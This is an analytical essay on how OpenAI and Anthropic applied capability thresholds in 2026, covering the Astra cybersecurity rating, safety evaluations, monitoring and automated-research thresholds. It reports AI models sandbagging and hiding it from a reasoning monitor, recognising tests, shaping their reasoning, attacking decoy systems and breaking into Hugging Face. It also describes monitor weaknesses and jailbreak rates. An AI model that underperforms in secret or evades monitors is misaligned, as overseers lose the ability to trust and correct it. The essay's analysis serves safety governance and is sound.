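OpenAI and Anthropic kept building models while they added biological safeguards in 2025. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity is more disruptive, because the company must halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached this level. Less than four weeks later, it had confirmed the rating and released the model. This is the most detailed example of how a capability threshold changes what a developer does.

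### Two ways to reach Critical

OpenAI gives two definitions of Critical, and a model has to meet only one. The first covers a model that, with no human help, can find flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems and build working zero-day exploits for them. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't know about, so no patch exists when the attack comes. A hardened system has extra layers of defense. For example, a modern browser runs web pages in a sandbox, which keeps malicious code away from the rest of the computer.

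The second definition covers a model that can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal.

A model can meet the first definition by making tools for an attack, without attacking anyone. For example, a model that finds and exploits new flaws in 30 widely used programs is Critical because it can break many systems, even if it can't work its way through a company's network. The second definition requires a complete attack but doesn't require "many" flaws, or perhaps any new ones. A model that never finds a new flaw could meet it by inventing a way to combine stolen passwords with badly configured servers and using that method to copy the records of well-defended banks.

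Both definitions require the model to work alone. A model that made skilled hackers 50 times faster but needed a person to redirect it every few hours would not meet either definition, although a criminal gang might prefer it to a model that did. OpenAI's lower level, High, could cover such a model if the model removed a bottleneck that keeps attackers from working at scale.

Neither definition compares AI with people. Security researchers already find unknown flaws in hardened browsers, so a model can be Critical without outperforming them. The new danger is that someone with access to the model could find such flaws without being or hiring a security researcher.

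OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many" or which systems are "critical." Its staff have to decide whether two hardened systems are enough, and whether a web browser is critical or only systems like power grid controls are.

### From the August finding to the release

OpenAI reached its conclusion on the night of August 6 and published it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Test results from the previous few days had shown large gains in hacking and coding, and expert assessments supported them. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and encrypted model weights. It also began monitoring every use in which Astra acted through tools. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that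 this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

On August 18 OpenAI described a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work with Astra. Safety research would be the first work to move to the more secure systems.

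According to the same post, small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI systems that examine its reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the model. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. In the most serious cases, staff should then pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after detection. That is short compared with the time Astra needs to build a difficult exploit, but long enough for it to use one it has already built.

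OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28. On September 1 it announced that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical definition. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, at first to a limited set of organizations. Paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get access over the following days, according to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*.

### What the threshold caused

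In an accident during a test shortly before the August finding, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was already tightening its security as a result, so not every later change can be attributed to the finding. OpenAI's posts and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) make it possible to separate most of the effects of the two.

| Measure | Cause |
|---|---|
| Immediate pause on research work in which leading models could run code or reach the internet | Hugging Face incident |
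| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Mainly the Hugging Face incident |
| Monitoring of tool use in training and tests, for GPT-5.6 Sol and stronger models | Mainly the Hugging Face incident |
| Hold on the largest training run | Both |
| Monitoring of all other tool use by Astra | August 7 finding |
| Pause on Astra work that did not meet the stricter security rules | August 7 finding |
| Alignment tests that Astra models must pass before internal use | August 7 finding |
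| Limits on cyber functions at release | Critical rating |

The causes of the training pause are the least clear. In August OpenAI cited both the incident and the possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down. In September it wrote that it had paused training for two weeks after the incident to strengthen its systems.

If that account is right, the most dramatic measure would probably have happened without any threshold. The threshold had narrower effects, putting Astra under stricter rules than other models and determining what the public could do with it. These effects still matter because Astra had played no part in the break-in. Without a definition of Critical, OpenAI would have had less reason to treat Astra differently from the models that were involved.

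### The tests behind the rating

OpenAI ran automated tests of Astra's hacking ability, without the safeguards that ordinary users face, and compared the results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High. It also hired Irregular, an outside security company.

| Test | What the model had to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in a browser component | 100% | 78.5% |
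| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Exploit 20 newer flaws in the same component | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym | Exploit 869 known flaws in various programs | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, in one attempt | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Irregular's FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |

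The perfect score is the least informative result in the table, because Astra's training data probably described some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different, older one from its training data. OpenAI therefore built the newer version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra's score fell to 39%, which was still seven times Sol's. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during this test.

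These tests mostly start with a known flaw, whereas the first definition of Critical requires a model to find its own. OpenAI's experts tested whether Astra could do this on a widely used browser and an operating system, both hardened against attack. They gave it a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents, or helper copies of itself. The experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research.

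Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the defenses in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating system, it needed less than 12 hours to use an unknown flaw to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and did not name the products.

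### Did Astra meet the definition?

OpenAI hasn't said which of the two definitions Astra met. Its summary follows the first, but in looser terms. OpenAI says that Astra can exploit unknown flaws in many "well-protected" systems without a person "guiding each step," whereas the first definition requires hardened, critical systems and no human intervention.

On a strict reading of the Critical threshold, the public evidence falls somewhat short. The expert exercises covered only two hardened targets, which may not count as "many," and in the browser exercise a person had to notice the missing defenses and send Astra back to work. In Irregular's tests, Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's tests had no public internet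 access, whereas OpenAI's experts allowed web searches.

However, OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on ability. The two targets were also hard. A model that can break a leading browser and an operating system in under two days each can probably break many less carefully defended systems. I think the rating was reasonable, and any error was in the safer direction.

A finding that a model is dangerous is also more reliable than a finding that it isn't, because a model can deliberately fail a hacking test but can't fake a working exploit. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra underperforming in secret. This casts little doubt on the Critical rating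 for cybersecurity, but more on OpenAI's finding that Astra is below Critical for biological weapons.

OpenAI published the definition and many of the results, so outsiders can debate this question, which they can't do with the NSA's classified cyber benchmark.

### Why OpenAI could release a Critical model

OpenAI's framework allows the company to release a High or even Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. After a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership judged that Astra's safeguards met this standard.

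OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra attacking someone without being asked. The main protection against misuse is that Astra refuses advanced cyber work for most users. They can have it review code and fix flaws, but it usually refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. OpenAI planned to give approved defenders more access through a program called Daybreak Blue, starting with a small group of testers.

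| Task | Standard Astra | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Write proof-of-concept exploits | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Simulate attacks to test defenses | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

The essay *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) says that OpenAI shipped the model without the part that earned it the Critical rating. This is true of what most users can do but misleading about the model, which still has the ability. Refusals and filters keep most users from using it.

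Much therefore depends on whether attackers can get around the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model's training, although separate filters and account bans would stop some of those. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's automated searches found new techniques that elicited help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. More such techniques almost certainly exist, and OpenAI concedes this about AI models in general.

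The limits also affect defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected the limits to prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses. For example, a hospital's security team without special access might learn from Astra that its software has a flaw but be unable to get the exploit that would prove how urgent the repair is.

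To guard against unauthorized attacks by Astra itself, OpenAI relies on training and on a monitor like the one it uses internally. The training seems to have helped. In a test with decoy systems that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task, Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI warns in the system card that a lack of failures in tests doesn't establish that Astra will behave reliably elsewhere, partly because it sometimes recognizes that it is being tested.

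The monitor also has weaknesses. It runs alongside the model, so the model can take a harmful action before the monitor intervenes, and for some requests from outside developers it can send an alert but can't pause the conversation. Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. The UK AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. In OpenAI's decoy test, a monitor with access to both Astra's actions and its reasoning still detected every successful attack, even when staff had told the model to hide its actions.

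### Did OpenAI follow its own halt rule?

The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet "a Critical standard." OpenAI had not written such a standard when it published this rule in April 2025. It expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that threshold before the update.

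Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down development" of Astra until it had the right safeguards, and that the framework required this. A duty to slow development is weaker than a duty to halt it. In August OpenAI paused the work that failed its new requirements and let the rest continue.

OpenAI has two reasonable defenses. First, the rule applies to models that reach Critical, and until OpenAI confirmed that rating on September 1, it had only failed to rule it out. By then, the company had spent weeks building the safeguards. Second, the rule requires OpenAI only to specify the required safeguards, so a halt could end as soon as it had done so.

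The second defense exposes a flaw in the rule. If the developer can end a halt by writing its own requirements, the halt can be very short. OpenAI also wrote its requirements for a model it had already largely built and wanted to sell. The August and September posts describe the controls on Astra in some detail, but they don't set a general standard for the next Critical model. OpenAI accepted real delays and costs, but a company under more financial pressure could have followed the same rule and done much less.

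Critics had anticipated the problem. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the 2025 text as clearly better than the old one but said it "isn't much of a commitment," because the sections on safeguards don't say how confident OpenAI must be that they work. There had also been a dispute about High, the level below Critical. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments with GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's first model rated High for cybersecurity.

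The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* criticizes OpenAI's staffing, reporting that the company dissolved its preparedness team in July, weeks before the most important test of its framework. OpenAI had described this as streamlining before a possible stock market listing. Other employees evidently did the work on Astra, but a framework that depends so much on judgment needs people whose main job is to apply it.

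The framework also lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and find that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Those conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the last one.

OpenAI promised in August to revise the framework and involve outside organizations. Astra made that revision urgent, but it came too late for Astra itself, which OpenAI still rated by the 2025 definitions in September. The company has yet to show how it would treat the next model. Later that month it rated two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, High for cybersecurity and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Its predecessor already met the Critical definition,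 so it should also count as Critical unless OpenAI deliberately removed some of its hacking ability. GPT-6.2 Sol is harder to classify because its predecessor was rated only High.

### The "AGI era"

At Astra's launch OpenAI also spoke of an "AGI era," and Greg Brockman said that AGI had arrived, according to the newsletter Latent Space. This was arguably a bigger announcement than a cybersecurity rating, but it triggered nothing because OpenAI's framework has no AGI level. The laws of California, New York and the European Union don't use the term to decide which models they cover, and Microsoft's payments had stopped depending on it in April.

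OpenAI could now use the term freely, and outsiders could not tell whether it was reporting a finding or advertising a product. The Critical rating was more informative because it referred to a published definition, and declaring it meant OpenAI had to restrict a product it was about to sell.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had faced a similar decision in April 2026, but without such a rule. It judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at hacking than earlier models. It gave the model only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software.

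Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to restrict the release of Mythos Preview. The July 2026 version has no threshold for hacking, so unless Anthropic removed one between April and July, the restriction was purely a matter of judgment. Mythos Preview had probably crossed the policy's threshold for known biological weapons, but that threshold calls for filters and better security, and Anthropic had already made Claude Opus 4 generally available with both.

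Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The first definition of Critical in OpenAI's rules requires a model to both find and exploit flaws, so on Epoch AI's evidence it would have been hard to say whether Mythos Preview qualified.

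Anthropic didn't need to settle that question before it acted, which is the main advantage of relying on judgment. A company can respond to a danger even if its rules don't describe it or the model doesn't fully meet a definition. Anthropic's restriction was also stricter than OpenAI's. It kept the whole model from the public, so outsiders couldn't try to jailbreak it, whereas anyone with a paid ChatGPT account could soon try to get past Astra's refusals.

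The disadvantage is that nobody could have held Anthropic to it. If the company had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, it would have broken no cyber threshold of its own. Anthropic did continue the practice for a while. According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, it launched Claude Fable 5.1 for general use on September 1, the day OpenAI announced the Critical rating, and reserved Mythos 5.1 for selected organizations. But a company can change a practice without notice, and it has a strong commercial reason to do so if it expects a rival to release an equally capable model within weeks.

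## Thresholds for automated AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for AI that speeds up or automates AI research. A model could cross one of these and still be useless to a terrorist or a hacker. The danger is that new abilities would arrive faster than a company could test for them and build safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic came close to its threshold and may have crossed it, but the company withheld much of the evidence outsiders would need to judge whether it had.

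### The current definitions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Its examples of such fields are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI, but Anthropic currently tests for this capability only in AI research.

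Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

- Capabilities improve at double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
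- Automated research is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), a model reaches High for self-improvement if its effect is like "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant," compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent." The lagging indicator is a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from o1 to o3, two of its early reasoning models, which would then take about four weeks.

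Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework also had two levels. A model reached the lower level if it made AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast. It reached the higher level if it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. DeepMind has since revised the framework, so these levels may have changed.

### What the thresholds trigger

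| Threshold | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's High | Security controls |
| OpenAI's Critical | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards |
| Anthropic's automated research | Security projects, logging, alignment tests and outside review, but no automatic halt |

OpenAI requires fewer safeguards at its High level for self-improvement than at its High level for cybersecurity, which also calls for protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. This is odd, because a model that does AI research works inside the company, where it could do the most damage to later models. AI Lab Watch noticed the gap in 2025 and tentatively wished that internal use of such a model would trigger the same protection. OpenAI treats the High level for self-improvement mainly as a deadline for making significant progress on the safety research and security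 that Critical would require.

Anthropic wants an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behavior by employees and models. It also plans unconventional security research, and it wants its staff to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programs combined.

Its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone, are far stricter. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a leading government could not steal or misuse the model, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could get around the controls. The developer should also allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety, since those systems may have done much of the research behind it.

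### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, had a threshold for AI that could copy itself and adapt without human help. Version 2.0, in October 2024, reduced this to a checkpoint that prompted more testing, and added a threshold for AI research. In March 2025, version 2.1 split the research threshold into two levels, one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for causing a dramatic acceleration.

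The entry-level threshold soon became hard to apply. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than the company would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk from models that pursue goals of their own. The company was already writing reports on this risk for its strongest new models.

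Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold. It moved the danger of sabotage to a separate threshold and kept only dramatic acceleration as the threshold for AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) applied this research threshold once the company judged a model able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year."

Readers pointed out that this could mean AI doubling either the rate at which capabilities improve or the productivity of the people who improve them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on April 2, clarified that the company meant the rate of capability improvement. On its website, Anthropic called this a clarification that did not significantly change the policy, but in the document's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to how it would apply the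 threshold.

### Why doubling productivity doesn't double progress

The two readings differ because researchers need computing power as well as ideas. They have to test a promising algorithm in experiments, and AI tools that write code faster don't increase the number of chips available for those experiments.

A simple formula shows how large the difference can be. Let L be the amount of research labor, C the compute available for experiments, and a a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much labor matters:

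progress = L^a × C^(1−a)

If labor and compute matter equally, a is 0.5. If AI then makes every researcher twice as productive and compute stays the same, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41. To double progress, researchers would have to become four times as productive, because 4^0.5 is 2.

| Importance of labor (a) | Progress if productivity doubles | Productivity needed to double progress |
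|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23 times | 10.1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 4 times |
| 0.7 | 1.62 times | 2.7 times |

Under the productivity reading, then, Anthropic could have crossed its threshold when progress was only 41% faster.

It may have done so by mid-2026. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR applied several economic models to this figure, and in all of them coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output (Kwa, 2026). The calculation assumes that each line of code is as useful and as concise as before, which is doubtful when AI writes much of it. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with him. But if Kwa is right, whether Anthropic's models had reached the threshold depended on which of the two readings was used.

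The capabilities reading may be even more demanding than the formula suggests. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, so "effective" compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute has to grow 81-fold (9 × 9). If compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. If a is 0.5, tripling the pace of research requires nine times the labor productivity.

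In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, uses similar reasoning to estimate that AI must make researchers about four to nine times as productive to double overall progress. She then raises the figure to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. A tenfold gain would be as if each researcher had ten working days for every calendar day. Giving each researcher nine colleagues would usually achieve less, since ten people rarely do ten times as much useful work as one.

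Anthropic staff informally estimated that AI sped up their work about twelvefold. That fits Cotra's estimate well, but people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) made this criticism in May, when it reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

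### A higher bar in version 3.4

On July 8, Anthropic changed the threshold again. Version 3.1 had compared progress only with what the company would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 added the comparison with the fastest sustained rate in the past.

Suppose Anthropic's capability score used to rise by 10 points a year at its fastest. The easy gains then run out, so the score would rise by only 5 points a year without AI, but AI research tools restore the rate to 10. Progress is twice as fast as it would have been without AI, which meets version 3.1's doubling condition, but it is no faster than before, so it does not meet version 3.4's.

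Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement. If AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at the same pace. This reasoning makes sense, but half of the progress in the example depends on AI, which could leave a company very exposed to sabotage or hidden errors. Anthropic would have to rely on its separate sabotage threshold to address that risk.

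Version 3.4 also requires that the trend "seems likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could."

Anthropic's policy says the company will consider the threshold for automated AI research met if "we determine" that it is. Inconclusive evidence now leaves this threshold untriggered, even though Anthropic calls the ability difficult to define. This reverses the "cannot rule out" standard, under which inconclusive evidence was enough to give Claude Opus 4 biological safeguards in 2025.

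### Does OpenAI's fivefold rule trigger too late?

OpenAI's lagging indicator requires a much faster pace than Anthropic's threshold. A May 2026 LessWrong post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objected that the indicator would trigger only after about three years of progress. The post interprets "several months" as six and assumes that the pace immediately rises to five times normal and stays there. Six months at that pace would bring 30 months of ordinary progress, which the post rounds up to about three years.

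| Rule | Pace | Time at that pace | Ordinary progress in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, if "several" means three | 5 times normal | 3 months | 15 months |
| OpenAI, if it means six | 5 times normal | 6 months | 30 months |
| OpenAI, if it means seven | 5 times normal | 7 months | 35 months |
| Anthropic, if it waits for a full year of data | 2 times normal | 12 months | 24 months |

If "several months" means three, OpenAI's rule would apply after less progress than Anthropic's would with a full year of data. This assumes that a company jumps suddenly from its normal pace to five times that pace, which is unlikely. If the pace instead rises steadily to that level over a year, it averages three times normal, so the company makes 36 months of ordinary progress before OpenAI's three-month count begins. The pace passes double after three months, when the company has made about four and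 a half months of ordinary progress. Anthropic could act then, because its rule covers an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

So the post is right that the lagging indicator is late, and its own assumption probably understates how late. Its case for basically ignoring the leading indicator is less convincing. The post argues that a warning no longer helps once a model does research better than the best humans. But such a model could exist well before progress reaches five times the normal pace. In the formula above, with a at 0.5, a fivefold pace requires researchers to be 25 times as productive. A shortage of chips could delay that pace until long after AI had surpassed the best scientists, and the leading indicator would then be useful.

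OpenAI's other thresholds still apply. A company that made three years of progress in seven months would very likely produce a model that reached Critical in cybersecurity along the way. Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity without any finding of fivefold progress.

The post's complaint about measurement is harder to answer. OpenAI doesn't define a "generational" improvement or explain how to tell whether two steps between models are equally large. It also gives no test for a superhuman research scientist. The post reports that self-improvement was the only one of OpenAI's tracked areas in which no outside organization evaluated GPT-5.5.

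As a replacement, the post proposes that an independent body evaluate models and that OpenAI halt when a model's time horizon passes two months. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. In November, METR estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. Two months of full-time work is roughly 340 hours, almost 13 times as long, or about 3.7 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach the limit in about 13 months, around the end of 2027.

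That rule would be easy to understand, and OpenAI couldn't reinterpret it after seeing the results. But applying it would require tasks that take people two months, and enough people to attempt them.

### Comparing AI with the best researchers

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its milestones by comparing AI with the best humans rather than by the pace of progress. In its 2025 scenario "AI 2027," a superhuman coder can do the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, but faster and cheaply enough that the company can run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of the best researcher's work, including deciding which experiments to run.

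These milestones resemble OpenAI's leading indicator but specify more precisely which humans the AI is compared with. An evaluator could, at least in principle, give the AI and top researchers the same projects before the company uses the AI to develop its next model. A rule based on the pace of progress requires months of results, and by then the AI has already helped build its successors.

A threshold that compares AI with people can also trigger later than one based on the pace of progress. If AI did nearly all the coding, analysis and writing at a company while people still chose the research questions, the pace of progress could double even though AI fell short of the best researchers in judgment. Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. In an update published on November 10, all of the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers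 to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, which implies that it did not exist yet. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled.

The forecast was much earlier than the group's previous one, in which even the most aggressive forecaster gave only a 50% chance of such a system before 2029. The main evidence for the change was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research, so the update adds little independent evidence that the speed-up is real.

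### Three ways to measure the speed-up

Anthropic and OpenAI both need a measure of how fast AI is improving, and the available measures give very different answers.

| Measure | Models | How much faster | Earlier period |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Leading public models | About 2 times | Before METR's early 2026 update |
| Anthropic's capability index | Anthropic's | 1.9 times | March 2024 to October 2025 |
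| The same analysis with more developers | All developers' | 1.4 times | The same |
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI's | About 7 times | 2022 through 2025 |

Time horizons used to double about every seven months. After METR updated its method in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* reported that they were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The post forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's report of November 20 found a doubling time of 3.6 months, still about tenfold a year.

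Automated research probably contributed little to the earlier jump. Epoch AI found that three of the four measures it studied had accelerated, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Progress was two to three times as fast for these models as for others. People invented that technique, so a rule triggered by any doubling would have produced a false alarm. Anthropic's comparison with the fastest earlier rate helps prevent such false alarms, because that baseline already includes much of the gain from reasoning.

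Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. On November 22, OpenAI published its record of this loss for models predicting the company's own code. METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

A small drop in loss can bring a large gain in ability or hardly any, so a sevenfold faster fall in loss doesn't necessarily amount to sevenfold progress. If it did, OpenAI would already have passed its fivefold pace for several months. OpenAI's rule also requires the model itself to cause the faster progress, and the data don't show whether AI or people found the improvements. Still, the framework gives no reason to prefer one measure over another, and the choice could determine whether OpenAI has to halt development.

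The November time-horizon report also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. In the report's title, METR describes the abilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure."

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In August, Anthropic published its second public assessment of 2026, the *Risk Report* (2026). The company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

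METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two." METR is surely right, because Anthropic publicly stated which side of the threshold it thought it was on without saying that it could hardly tell.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. It also says it is plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its "early warning threshold."

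METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more evidence than Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which used only the company's internal report. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the project, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to the company's models, mostly to analyze data.

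METR's central estimate was a doubling on well-specified tasks, but METR wrote that a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. The estimate of 1.9 from the capability index has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9. The figure for all developers is lower, at 1.4, possibly because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

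METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and thought other factors had played a larger role in late 2025.

Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, concludes from it that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and METR's central estimate is that progress is now about double that rate. But version 3.4 also requires progress to be double what Anthropic would expect today without AI's help, which is harder to meet.

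If the earlier pace is 1 and the current pace is 2, the acceleration is 1. If AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration, AI adds 0.8 and other factors add 0.2, so the pace without AI would be 1.2. The current pace is 1.67 times that, short of the 2.4 needed to double it. If the true pace is 3, the top of the range METR considers plausible, the pace without AI would be 1.4. The true pace would then be 2.1 times the pace without AI, and Anthropic would meet a strict reading of its rule. The evidence therefore doesn't show that Anthropic has met this reading, but the estimates are too close to the threshold to rule it out.

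The other two conditions are easier. An 80% share is clearly substantial, and METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic also seems to expect the remaining gap to close. Cotra quotes a filing published in early November for its planned share sale, in which the company warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, that warning is close to a finding that the threshold has been met.

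Outsiders can't investigate the question much further because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, explaining that it could speed up other AI developers. This is a good reason to keep research methods secret, since publishing them could worsen the race that the threshold is meant to detect. But the redactions leave the public with METR's conclusions and few of the reasons for them. News coverage simplified even the conclusions. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly," which could mean either faster progress or busier researchers, the two things version 3.1 was meant to separate.

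### Has OpenAI reached High?

OpenAI cited rapid progress in its internal research as one reason for its August slowdown, but the threshold it named was for cybersecurity. It later published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, which describes how its researchers use coding agents. Willison (2026) comments that 2026 was the year this kind of work took off at the company.

By late 2026, these agents were probably worth at least as much to a researcher as a good mid-career engineer was in 2024. Models could often complete tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, and a researcher could run several at once. The High threshold therefore looks easy for the newest models to meet. A finding that they had reached it would change little, because it requires only security controls, and Astra's cyber rating had already led OpenAI to adopt stricter ones.

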